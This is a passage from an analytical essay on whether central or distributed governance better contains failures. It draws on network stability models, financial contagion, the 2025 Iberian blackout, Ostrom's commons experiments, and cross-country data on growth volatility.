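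Even a small number of governments can fail to agree. Bostrom points to the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger and could have greatly reduced it by giving up most of their weapons. After decades of effort, they had achieved only limited disarmament. Deudney could answer that their restraint prevented nuclear war, although nobody knows how much luck contributed.

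Bostrom agrees with Somin that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, it might never allow the experiments that could show a better way. Bostrom's own argument requires only a body that can prevent devastating wars and control the most dangerous technologies, while countries decide everything else. Somin doubts that such limits would hold, because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, often during crises. None of the three has become a dictatorship, but all had foreign rivals throughout, and their citizens could leave.

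## Network models: when links contain a failure and when they spread it

Bostrom's worry about a single point of failure and Taleb's trust in small units both depend on how far a failure spreads. Ecologists, physicists and economists have studied this using models that have parts and links but no rulers. A link is anything that lets the condition of one part affect another, such as a predator eating its prey, a power cable or a loan.

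### How many links a system can bear

Many ecologists once expected food webs with more species and more links to be steadier. Robert May challenged this in a short article in *Nature* in 1972, long before he wrote about banks with Haldane. He imagined $S$ species in equilibrium. If something pushes one species off its equilibrium, that species drifts back by itself at a rate of 1. Each species affects any other with probability $C$, called the connectance. The strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. When $S$ is large, the system almost certainly returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance if

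$$\sigma\sqrt{SC}<1,$$

and almost certainly does not if the left side is greater than 1.

Each species is affected by about $SC$ others. Because the effects are random, they partly cancel, as the errors of Sah's many rulers do, so their combined strength grows only with the square root of $SC$. The left side of the inequality measures this combined strength, and the 1 on the right is a species' own tendency to return to equilibrium. When the combined effects are stronger than that tendency, a small disturbance grows.

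With $\sigma=0.3$ and $C=0.1$, $\sigma\sqrt{SC}$ is 0.95 for a system of 100 species, which is stable, and 1.34 for a system of 200, which is not. At this $\sigma$, stability requires $SC<11.1$, so each species can be affected by about 11 others, however many there are in total. The system of 200 is stable again if its connectance falls to 0.055.

In May's random model, dividing the system into modules helps only if it also reduces the number of links. If the 200 species form two separate groups of 100 and each group keeps a connectance of 0.1, both groups are stable at 0.95, but the system has lost half of its links. If the system instead keeps all its links and moves them inside the groups, the connectance within each group doubles to 0.2 and the result is 1.34 again.

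Jacopo Grilli, Tim Rogers and Stefano Allesina (2016) studied cases where the effects do not average out to zero. According to the review *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), they scored a network by how far its links concentrate inside groups:

$$Q=\frac{W-E}{T}.$$

Here $W$ is the number of links inside groups, $E$ is the number expected there by chance, and $T$ is the total number of links in the network. If 80 of 100 links lie within groups and chance would put 50 there, $Q$ is 0.3. Modularity had a moderate stabilising effect when the groups were of similar size and species harmed each other on balance. The opposite pattern, in which links run mostly between groups, was highly destabilising unless the average effect of species on each other was close to zero. These results give some conditional support to Taleb's preference for modules, and clearer evidence against arrangements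 where every unit depends mainly on units outside its own group.

May also uses "stable" in the narrow sense that Holling contrasted with resilience, meaning a quick return to equilibrium. The budworm forest would be unstable by that definition even though it persists.

### Hubs

Suppose 20 towns can reach one another only through a capital. If one of the 21 places fails at random, the others stay connected 20 times out of 21. An attacker who disables the capital cuts all 20 towns off from one another.

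Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, found the same contrast in far less extreme networks. They compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, all nodes had roughly the same number of links. In the other, most nodes had few links and a few, the hubs, had very many. They then removed nodes and measured the average length of the shortest path between the rest. Removing 5% of the nodes at random did not lengthen paths in the hub network, since a random failure nearly always hits a node with few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the average path length. In the evenly linked network, removing the most-linked nodes did hardly more damage than removing nodes at random.

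They repeated the test on a map of the internet as it then was, with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the path length, but removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The network fell apart when about 3% of nodes, fewer than 200, were removed in this targeted way. Albert and Barabási's review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* reports a similar pattern in food webs, which would break up only after losing about 95% of species at random, but after losing about 20% if the best-connected species went first.

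Nobody planned the internet's hubs. In the model that Albert and colleagues used, hubs form because new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Many independent choices can therefore produce a network with a few critical points, and a country with a strong central government could in principle build one without any. Networks with hubs withstand random failures well but are vulnerable to targeted attacks, which fits Taleb and Treverton's point that plotters prefer a state with one capital to seize. But the model only considers paths between nodes, so a failed node disappears and harms its neighbours only by cutting a route.

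### Networks that depend on one another

Failures spread further when one network depends on another. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives the example of power stations and the computer servers that control them. When a station fails, the servers it supplies go down, and the stations those servers control then shut down too. This can black out more than half of the system.

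Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues had turned this into a general model in a 2009 paper with the same title. Every node in network A depends on one node in network B, and vice versa. When some nodes in A fail at random, others lose their connection to the main body of the network and fail too. The partners in B of all these failed nodes then fail, which cuts off more nodes in B, whose partners in A fail, and so on until no more nodes fail.

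The end state is easy to calculate if the links in both networks are random and each node has $k$ of them on average. Let $p$ be the share of nodes in A that survive the initial failure and $P$ the share that still work at the end. A node works only if it survived, it has a link to the main body of its own network, and its partner has one too. Each of those links exists with probability $1-e^{-kP}$, so

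$$P=p\left(1-e^{-kP}\right)^2.$$

With $k=4$, an initial failure of 38% of the nodes leaves 37% working, but an initial failure of 39% leaves none. A single network of the same kind that lost 39% of its nodes would still have 54% connected, and it would shrink gradually to nothing only as the loss approached 75%. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this abruptness as the distinguishing feature of dependent networks. It makes a system hard to judge by its record, because a system may survive one failure and then collapse completely after a slightly larger one.

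Buldyrev and colleagues found that a wide spread in the number of links per node protects a single network against random failure but makes networks that depend on each other more vulnerable to it. A hub, or highly connected node, in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other, so it can fail when that node fails.

Separate ownership does not protect against a shared dependency. If one country's hospitals, payments and telephones belong to hundreds of independent organisations that all need the same power grid, a grid failure can stop them all at once. A hospital can protect itself with a generator that works without the grid.

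### Four banks and two sizes of shock

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that widespread lending between banks can make them either safer or less safe, depending on the size of the shock. Before that, some economists thought such lending made banks safer because many creditors share a loss, while others thought it made them less safe because more links let the loss spread.

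A simple version of their model has four banks. Each earns 10 in a normal year and must first pay 9 to outside creditors, such as depositors, leaving a surplus of 1. Each also owes other banks 12 and is owed 12 by them. A bank that cannot pay in full fails, and its long-term investments become worthless. Suppose one bank, Ash, loses 3.5 of its earnings.

Suppose first that every bank lends equally to the other three. Ash has 6.5 in earnings and collects 12 from the others. After paying its depositors, it has 9.5 left for the 12 it owes the other banks, so it fails, 2.5 short. Each of its three creditors loses about 0.83, which a surplus of 1 can cover, so no other bank fails.

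If the banks instead lend in a ring, Ash's only creditor takes the whole loss of 2.5. It uses up its surplus and fails, passing 1.5 to the next bank, which also fails and passes 0.5 to the last bank, the only one to survive. If the banks lend in two separate pairs, Ash and its partner both fail, and because their joint surplus is only 2, Ash's depositors lose the remaining 1.5. The other pair is unaffected.

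| How the banks lend | Banks that fail, shock of 3.5 | Depositors' loss | Banks that fail, shock of 8 | Depositors' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each to all the others | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| In a ring | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| In two separate pairs | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |

With a shock of 8, full lending goes from the best pattern to tied for worst. The four banks' combined surplus of 4 cannot absorb the loss, and wide lending spreads it to all of them. Lending in pairs limits the failures to two banks, but at the expense of Ash's depositors.

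Acemoglu and colleagues prove the general version. If there are $n$ banks with normal earnings $a$ and priority debts $v$, the critical shock is

$$\varepsilon^*=n(a-v),$$

the surplus of the whole system, provided that the banks owe one another enough for losses to spread at all. Below it, lending equally to everyone is the safest pattern and the ring is the most dangerous. Above it, both are as bad as any pattern can be, and weakly linked groups do better. The system has two shock absorbers, the surplus of healthy banks and the claims of the failed bank's own depositors. Dense links make the most of the surplus, and weak links force more of the loss onto the depositors. So the choice of pattern is partly a choice about who pays, a political question that the mathematics doesn't settle.

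If $m$ banks suffer a shock together, the critical size falls to $n(a-v)/m$. Under full lending, two simultaneous shocks of 3.5 bring down all four banks, although one such shock brought down only Ash. With separate pairs, two banks fail if both shocks hit the same pair and four fail if they hit different pairs. Modules contain correlated shocks only if those shocks hit the same module. In a federation, a drought may stay within one region, but a fall in the price of oil hits every oil-producing province.

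### How banks come to be alike

When the same shock hits all the banks, the links between them hardly matter. If each of the four banks loses 1.5, all four fail under every pattern of lending, though a loss of 1.5 at Ash alone would make only Ash fail. The identical banks in Haldane and May's arithmetic are exposed to the same shocks because each has diversified its holdings until they match the others'.

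VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* gives two reasons why competing banks may become more alike. Banks that fail together are likely to get a government rescue, so each has a reason to take the same risks as its rivals. A bank that makes itself more like the others also ignores the extra risk this creates for them. *Diversification and financial stability* reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which banks hold claims on one another and the market is in either a good or a bad state. In this model, the best amount of diversification is moderate even when spreading money costs nothing, but the banks' own incentives push them past it.

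Acemoglu and colleagues show in their 2013 working paper of the same title that a bank choosing its links considers how its failure would hurt its immediate creditors, but not the damage further along the chain. A network that banks build freely can therefore be more fragile than one they would all prefer.

It may take a central regulator to create the kind of financial system Taleb would want, with weakly linked and varied banks. As Collins explains in *Banking as an ecosystem*, Haldane and May suggested that regulators should aim for diversity among banks, consider modular structures, and set stricter requirements for banks whose failure would endanger the rest. But a regulator can also make the system less stable, for instance by having every bank measure risk in the same way.

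### What the models leave out

The physicist Neil Johnson objected to drawing policy from models like these before anyone had tested them statistically. *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*, in Scientific American, reports that he compared this to enlarging a paper plane to the size of a jumbo jet, which few people would board. The economist Thomas Lux was more favourable, and thought anyone who studies risk across the banking system needs to take stock of what is known about networks.

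Johnson's caution applies even more to governments, because the parts in these models have no aims and cannot change their behaviour. Real creditors stop lending when they hear rumours, and a province that sees trouble coming can close its border, ask for help or threaten to secede. Albert and colleagues include an attacker, but their network never defends or repairs itself. None of the models includes people redesigning the links after a failure, so they cannot represent the learning that Taleb and Ova both rely on. The models can show that a mechanism is possible and under what conditions it would operate, but finding out how often it does so requires observation.

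### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electric power, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators. The panel published its findings in March 2026, and its briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls the blackout "a local issue that escalated very quickly".

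The problem was voltage, which has to stay within a set range. Power plants can lower it by absorbing reactive power, and most have relays that disconnect them if the voltage gets too high. When a plant disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises for its neighbours.

In the half hour before the collapse, the grid went through two episodes of oscillation. The Spanish and French operators cut exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* recounts, pushed up the voltage. Soon after 12:32, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the reduction changed the reactive power by about 100 units (MVAr), in the direction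 that raises voltage. Then the cascade began:

- At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking with it 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing 165 MVAr.
- At 12:33:16 the system lost 727 MW around Badajoz, and within about a second another 928 MW across five provinces.
- At 12:33:19 the peninsula began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
- By 12:33:21 the ordinary lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and the collapse followed within seconds.

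Portugal had no disconnections until 12:33:18, but its grid collapsed with Spain's within seconds. Apart from a small area of France near the border, the rest of the continent was little affected. The automatic disconnection of the lines to France probably helped to contain the failure, as a boundary between modules should.

The cascade was abrupt, like those in Buldyrev's model, and it passed from neighbour to neighbour, as losses do among banks. Otherwise the models fit loosely. The first large loss was not a hub, and the failure did not spread through overloaded lines. Albustami and Taha say most studies of cascading blackouts follow the overload mechanism, so someone relying on those studies would have looked for the wrong mechanism.

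#### What central control could do

Spain has one national grid operator, Red Eléctrica, but it lacked the means to stop the cascade. Its main tools for lowering voltage were shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had to switch in the rest by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. The emergency plans in both countries cut off customers automatically, as intended, but engineers had designed them for a shortage of power, and cutting off demand tends to raise voltage further.

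The operator also lacked information. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on the main grid there was 417.9 kV, within the normal European limit of 420 kV. Relays often measure the voltage somewhere else, such as on the far side of a transformer, where the operator may not see it. The operator also had little view of rooftop solar panels, many of which disconnected too. This is close to Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge, although here the local information was in relay measurements rather than in the minds of shippers.

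Yet the separate owners also contributed to the blackout. Some plants had relays that disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and several large conventional generators often failed to give the voltage support expected of them. An engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* points out that the rules contained no penalty for this. Central rules contributed too, because Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kV at times, while some plants had to stay connected only up to that voltage, which sometimes left no margin.

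The blackout is therefore poor evidence on who should decide, but better evidence on how speed and uniformity affect the spread of failures. Thousands of plants followed the same rule and responded to a drop in output in the same unhelpful way, too fast for anyone to intervene. The panel recommends that plants adjust to the voltage they measure locally and that reactors switch automatically. Both are local responses under a common rule, which is closer to a polycentric order than to command from a control room.

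#### Restarting the grid

Engineers tried to restart Spain's grid from within, using plants that can start without outside power, and by extending power inwards from France and Morocco. Several internal attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, so neighbouring zones had to supply those regions. The links therefore mattered for recovery, as they did for Holling's mites. Telephone failures at generators and local distribution companies slowed the work, a small example of one network depending on another. Portugal had its whole grid back shortly after midnight and Spain at about four in the morning.

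It is still unclear who was to blame. The panel did not assign responsibility, and the cause of some disconnections is unknown because some plant owners had no recordings from the moments before the collapse (WattClarity, *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'*, 2026). González's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (2026) reports that Spain's markets regulator, the CNMC, has criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination and found that nobody had ever fully tested the restart procedure. By December 2026 the CNMC was preparing its first fines, for minor breaches. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the three cases the CNMC treats as very serious include those against Red Eléctrica's parent company and the utility Iberdrola.

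The panel's reforms also show how slowly a large system can improve after a failure. Power Magazine reports that the root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 grid failure in south-eastern Europe, so the panel began by amending two existing recommendations. Its recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

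## Experiments and field studies of groups that share a resource

People, unlike the parts of a network model, can make promises and punish one another. Hobbes expected little from promises without a ruler to enforce them: "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner tested this on small groups that shared a common-pool resource. Such a resource, like a fishery or an irrigation canal, has many users, and whatever one takes is gone for the rest.

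### Eight players and a shared pool

Ostrom, the wife and colleague of Vincent Ostrom, describes the game in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (2002). Eight players each receive 10 or 25 tokens in every round. A token that a player keeps out of the pool earns 5 units, like an hour of paid work. A token in the pool earns $23-0.25x$ units, where $x$ is the number of tokens that all the players together have put there. Compared with private work, the group therefore gains

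$$x(23-0.25x)-5x=18x-0.25x^2.$$

The group's gain peaks at 324 units, when the pool holds 36 tokens. But each extra token lowers the return on every token in the pool by 0.25, and the player who adds it bears only the loss on their own tokens. If the other seven have each put in eight, a player's eighth token is worth 5.25 units and a ninth would be worth 4.75, compared with 5 outside the pool. Selfish players should therefore put in eight each, for a total of 64, which gains the group only 128 units. Above 72 tokens, the group would earn more by not using the pool.

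Players who could not communicate achieved 34% of the possible gain when each had 10 tokens and 21% when each had 25. The table shows the results when players with 25 tokens had more options.

| What the players could do | Share of possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Choose alone, without talking | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
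| Pay to fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines that the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Talking helped groups even though nobody enforced their agreements. It did more than help players find the best total. When another researcher told players what that total was, their behaviour improved for only one round. Players who talked also made promises, came to trust each other and scolded the group when the total showed that someone had cheated. Fines without talk left groups worse off than no fines, because players used them too often, sometimes on people they suspected of having fined them.

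The 90% figure covers only groups that voted for fines, and those groups may already have been more cooperative than the rest. The experimenters also deducted the fines from players' earnings, so nobody could refuse to pay. Hobbes might say that the experimenters were acting as a central enforcer, though the players decided when to impose fines.

Groups also did worse when the temptation was greater. Those that talked before every round achieved 99% of the possible gain with 10 tokens per player, but 73% with 25. Ostrom compares the two settings to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and with chainsaws. An agreement that holds while people can do only limited damage may therefore fail once they get better tools, which gives some support to Bostrom's worry about new technology.

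### Paying to avoid a disaster

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game that resembles climate change more closely. Six players start with €40 each and choose in each of ten rounds whether to put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund. The target is €120, so a fair share is €20. If the fund reaches the target, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they lose it all with a probability they know from the start.

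| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Expected savings if nobody pays | Savings if everyone pays €20 | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, players were better off on average if nobody paid, so these groups' failure doesn't show that they couldn't cooperate. The 90% row is a better test because success would have left players about five times richer. Half of the groups at that risk still failed, though they fell only slightly short.

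Groups did better in a recent version of the game, which Luo, de Boer and colleagues ran with 312 people in Bonn in late 2024 and reported in *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (2025). Groups that missed the target lost 90% of their savings for certain, instead of facing a 90% chance of losing everything. Players could not talk, yet 88% of the groups succeeded. Luo and colleagues expected players to contribute less if they also faced a 20% chance of losing their savings whatever the group did, but 88% of those groups succeeded as well. In a third version, which raised the savings to make up for this extra risk, 94% did. The certain loss may have made the danger easier to understand, and the stakes were lower, since each player started with the equivalent of €10. The higher success rate therefore doesn't show that people have become more cooperative since 2008.

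Groups cooperate much less when they don't know where the danger starts. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that fear of crossing a known threshold made success almost certain, while uncertainty about its location made cooperation collapse. Uncertainty about how bad the consequences would be did not. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reviews later experiments in which cooperation also collapsed, although groups still cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. Governments have agreed to keep warming well below 2 °C, but nobody knows exactly at what temperature an ice sheet would start to collapse irreversibly. Central rule would not remove that uncertainty, but a central authority could choose a safety margin and enforce it.

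### Punishment by peers or by police

When people punish cheats at their own expense, everyone else benefits, so punishment is itself a public good. Someone who contributes to the common project but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider.

Even so, people often choose to join groups that allow punishment. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let players decide before each of 30 rounds whether to join a group with no sanctions or one whose members could pay to fine or reward each other. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, almost everyone had joined it and was contributing nearly everything, while contributions in the group without sanctions had fallen to almost nothing. Players could see the results of both groups and move freely between them, which is the kind of competition between jurisdictions that Somin values.

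In that experiment, players punished each other directly. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compared this with a "police" that players paid for in advance. Each player in a group of five could put €0.50 into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared out. After seeing the contributions, a player could pay €0.50 to fine one cheat €1. Alternatively, a player could pay a €0.50 tax beforehand, and every cheat then lost €1 for each taxpayer.

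After ten rounds, the rules changed so that people who contributed but didn't punish also had to pay the fine. From then on, most groups relied on the police. In the last ten rounds, a majority of players paid the tax 87.5% of the time, and three or more members of a group never punished directly in the same round. If all five paid the tax, a player who stopped would save €0.50 and lose €4.

Average earnings were about a third lower after the rule change. If everyone contributed and nobody paid for punishment, each player would earn €1.05 a round. If everyone also paid the tax, each would earn €0.55. Traulsen and colleagues conclude, with Hobbes in mind, that people set up a central authority to prevent the worst outcome, not to achieve the best one. But they set the cost of the police high to see whether players preferred a stable arrangement to an efficient one, so we can't infer much about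 real police forces from the size of the loss. Their police was also a rule in a computer program, which could not take bribes or seize power, so the experiment doesn't test Somin's fear of what a central enforcer might become, though it supports Hobbes on why people might want one.

### Many local institutions or one global one

*A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) uses a simulation to compare local and global enforcement. A hundred people meet in random groups of four, and a group avoids disaster if at least three members give up a tenth of their wealth. Otherwise, its members lose their remaining wealth with probability $r$. "Punishers" contribute and also pay a small tax for an institution that fines people who don't contribute. People tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally switch at random.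 A local institution works in any group with at least one punisher, while a global one needs 25 punishers among the 100 people and then covers everyone.

| Risk of disaster if a group fails | Groups that succeed with a global institution | Groups that succeed with local institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

When the risk is low, local institutions easily outperform a global one because they can start with only a few punishers. With ten punishers among the 100 people, about 35% of random groups contain at least one and so have working enforcement, while the global institution, which needs 25, has none. With 25 punishers the advantage reverses, since the global institution covers every group and local ones cover about 69%. But the global institution doesn't last, because once everyone contributes, the tax seems pointless and people stop paying it. When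 fewer than 25 punishers remain, enforcement disappears everywhere at once, so the global institution is a single point of failure even without a bad ruler.

The result depends heavily on one assumption, which is that each group of four can save itself. That suits an irrigation canal better than the climate. Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, point out that if the Netherlands cuts its emissions and Germany doesn't, the two countries still share the same climate. They ran an experiment with groups of nine, in which success depended on the whole group's total:

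- Nine players acting as a single group got close to the €180 target on average.
- Three teams of three, each with a target of €60, did significantly better when players also received up to €8 each for reaching their team's target.
- Teams that could fine one another did no better than teams that couldn't, although they imposed about nine fines per group.

The fines failed because whole teams had to pay them. When one member had contributed nothing, the two who had contributed their fair share lost money too, and they went on to contribute less than similar players in groups without fines. Economic sanctions between countries can have a similar effect on people who did nothing wrong. The success of the teams with rewards also supports decentralisation less clearly than the title suggests, because these teams were smaller than the single group and the experimenters paid them extra.

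Later models also support combining local and global governance. *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that local schemes worked best when they relied on rewards alone, and that a global scheme could also work if it adjusted its incentives. In *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (2019), many overlapping coalitions can evolve into a single regime that includes everyone. *A well-timed switch from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* (2020) likewise treats local agreements as a stage towards a global one.

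### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom's best-known evidence comes from outside the laboratory. For her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she studied mountain pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had run for between about a hundred and a thousand years, and compared them with others that had failed. She looked for specific rules that successful groups shared and found none, because the rules varied too much from place to place. What they did share was more general, and she called the common features design principles:

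- clear boundaries around the resource and the group that may use it;
- rules that suit local conditions and match each user's costs to their benefits;
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people who live under them;
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users;
- penalties that start small and grow for repeat offenders;
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes;
- a government that accepts the users' right to make their own rules;
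- for resources that belong to a larger system, several layers of governance, each nested within the next.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed over 100 studies and found that about two-thirds supported the principles. The last two principles matter to the dispute over central rule because they describe a polycentric order rather than an absence of government. Berkes (2002), in *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages*, similarly concludes from decades of research on commons that neither purely local nor purely higher-level management works well by itself. *What is commoning?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a case from Indonesia where the state gave 14 farming groups shared use of 750 hectares of forest for 35 years. A government decree makes it possible for the farmers to manage the land together.

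#### Irrigation in Nepal

In Nepal, farmers run some irrigation systems and a government agency runs others. Wai Fung Lam studied 150 of them in the 1990s. After allowing for differences in terrain, size and the number of farmers, he found that farmer-run systems were in better physical condition, delivered more water and grew more food. Who governed the system explained more of the variation than any other factor he measured. A later study of 229 systems found the same advantage. The farmers' systems did better even though their dams were often built from mud, trees and stones, while the agency's were modern and had foreign funding.

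In Shui Yan Tang's comparison of 47 irrigation systems in several countries, more than 70% of the farmer-run systems performed well, compared with about 40% of the government-run ones.

One objection is that these comparisons select for survivors. A village whose farmers distrust each other may never build a canal, or may build one and let it fall apart, so the farmer-run systems that researchers find belong to unusually cooperative villages. Lam's statistical analysis can control for terrain, but it can't easily control for trust. Transfers of canals from an agency to farmers provide a better test, and in Nepal the results were mixed. HR Wallingford, a British engineering research organisation, reported that the transfer at Khageri went fairly well. It was gradual, the canals were in good condition, the farmers were well educated and the irrigation department stayed involved. There was more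 trouble at West Gandak, a complex system that passed entirely to the farmers. So some of the farmers' advantage probably comes from the conditions in which they organise, and a government cannot reproduce that advantage just by handing over its canals.

China put the grasslands of Inner Mongolia under communes, then divided much of the land among households in the early 1980s, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's work. Both arrangements encouraged herders to settle in one place, and satellite images show that the land fared worse under both than under traditional groups that moved their herds. Household ownership is more decentralised than group ownership, but it did worse because a single plot was too small for the way the grassland worked.

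#### Unequal power

Self-government can also let the strongest neighbours rule the rest. Ostrom accepts that a coalition large enough to change the rules may impose losses on everyone else, and adds that outside authorities who enforce such rules can make this worse. In Nepal, small farmers, households headed by women and members of the lowest castes often get less water than others. But these groups tend to do better when farmers run the system than when an agency does, and Lam found that farmer-run systems also distributed water more equally.

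Inequality also causes problems in the laboratory. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) found that when players in the collective-risk game started with between €20 and €60, those with less bore an unfair share of the burden. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) also found that poorer players contributed disproportionately. A group may thus hold together because its weakest members would suffer most if it failed.

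### The polycentric case on climate change

In a 2009 paper for the World Bank and an article the following year, Ostrom applied her ideas to climate change. She argued that global emissions result from decisions by households, firms, towns and countries, and that many ways of cutting them bring benefits at each of these levels. Better insulation lowers a family's heating bill, and less traffic gives a city cleaner air. Communities therefore have reasons to act before any global treaty exists, and their example may push governments to agree on one. She didn't think local action would be enough by itself, and warned that some places would free ride or attract polluting firms from stricter neighbours.

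Whether local benefits can replace a treaty depends on how large they are. In the earlier example of twenty states, acting cost a state 10 and gave every state a benefit of 1. Suppose that acting also saves the state 4 in fuel. No state will act alone, since it would still lose 5, but a treaty now benefits its members once seven join, instead of eleven. A smaller treaty is easier to negotiate, but seven is also the largest stable size, so fewer states act than before. Every state acts without a treaty only when the local savings exceed 9. Ostrom's argument is therefore strongest for measures whose local savings nearly cover their cost, and a common authority would matter most for the expensive measures that remain.

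### From eight players to nearly 200 states

These studies refute the general claim that people cannot share a resource without a ruler. Anyone who thinks states need a common authority must therefore give a reason specific to states or to the kind of problem they face.

Group size is one reason these results may not carry over to states. Eight players form 28 pairs, while 195 states form almost 19,000. Ostrom compared the players who could not talk, and who did worst, to large unorganised groups using an international commons. That comparison may be too pessimistic, because diplomats meet constantly and governments can look up one another's records. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that even very limited communication helped players in groups of up to eleven. And if Somin is right, some problems need agreement among only a few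 major powers.

A government that disarms too early may lose the country, which is far more than the few euros a player loses by trusting the wrong person. Players with more tokens cheated more often, so promises probably hold less well at high stakes than these experiments suggest. States also cannot count on an experimenter to collect fines or stop one from robbing another.

The people who negotiate for states answer to voters or supporters at home. Milinski and Marotzke describe an experiment in which groups elected representatives to simulated climate conferences. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who refused to give way. The other representatives paid more to make up the difference, and the conferences reached their target.

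## Statistical comparisons of countries

Economists have compared large numbers of countries, which, unlike laboratory groups, can experience debt crises and civil wars. Much of this work bears on Sah's conjecture that societies perform more erratically when few people share authority.

### Growth under autocracy and democracy

*Democracy and the variability of economic performance* (Almeida and Ferreira, 2002) found that growth varies more in less democratic countries, both between countries over decades and from year to year within a country. The best and worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* reports that the variance of growth was 4.5 times larger in dictatorships, so the standard deviation was about twice as large.

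The political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen used a much longer record in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (2018). He covered 184 countries, some from the 1790s onwards, and calculated each country's average yearly growth in output per person for each decade.

| Average yearly growth over a decade | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
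| A tenth of decades were worse than | −1.6% | +0.1% |
| A twentieth of decades were worse than | −2.7% | −0.5% |

The last row matters most for judging the worst case. In one autocratic decade in twenty, the economy shrank by at least 2.7% a year, a loss of about a quarter of its output or more over the decade.

Autocracies also publish less reliable figures. The economist Luis Martínez compared official statistics with satellite images of night-time lights and estimated that the most authoritarian governments inflate their yearly growth by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. If every autocracy multiplied its true growth by 1.3, the true spread in their growth rates would be about 2.5 points instead of 3.2, still more than the democracies' 2.1.

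Autocracies differ from democracies in many other ways, so Knutsen also compared each country with itself at different times, allowing for income and for worldwide good and bad years. Democracies were about 5 percentage points less likely to have a shrinking economy five years later, compared with an overall risk of 34% in any year. The result for volatility was weaker. When he compared each country only with itself, the estimated effect of being a democracy halved, and he could no longer rule out chance. The effect held up better when he used a finer score for democracy instead of a yes-or-no measure. Some of democracies' lower volatility therefore comes from lasting features of the countries that became democratic.

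*Electing for stability*, by Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, compares the volatility of economic growth in democracies and other countries from 1960 to 2019, with between 98 and 151 countries in each decade. It measures volatility as the standard deviation of a country's yearly growth within a decade. Volatility was 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points lower in democracies, depending on the decade, and 0.5 to 2.5 points lower after controlling for religion, legal tradition, geography, climate and population density.

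Those controls cannot capture everything that makes a country both calm and democratic. Millemaci and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a factor that pushes countries towards democracy but should not affect volatility in any other way. They chose how long a population's ancestors had lived under the medieval Church, whose marriage rules broke up large kin groups and, on one theory, helped participatory government to develop. This method gave larger estimates, between 2.0 and 9.4 points. When they left out rich countries, the estimates were still negative in every decade but clearly distinguishable from chance only in the 1980s and 1990s.

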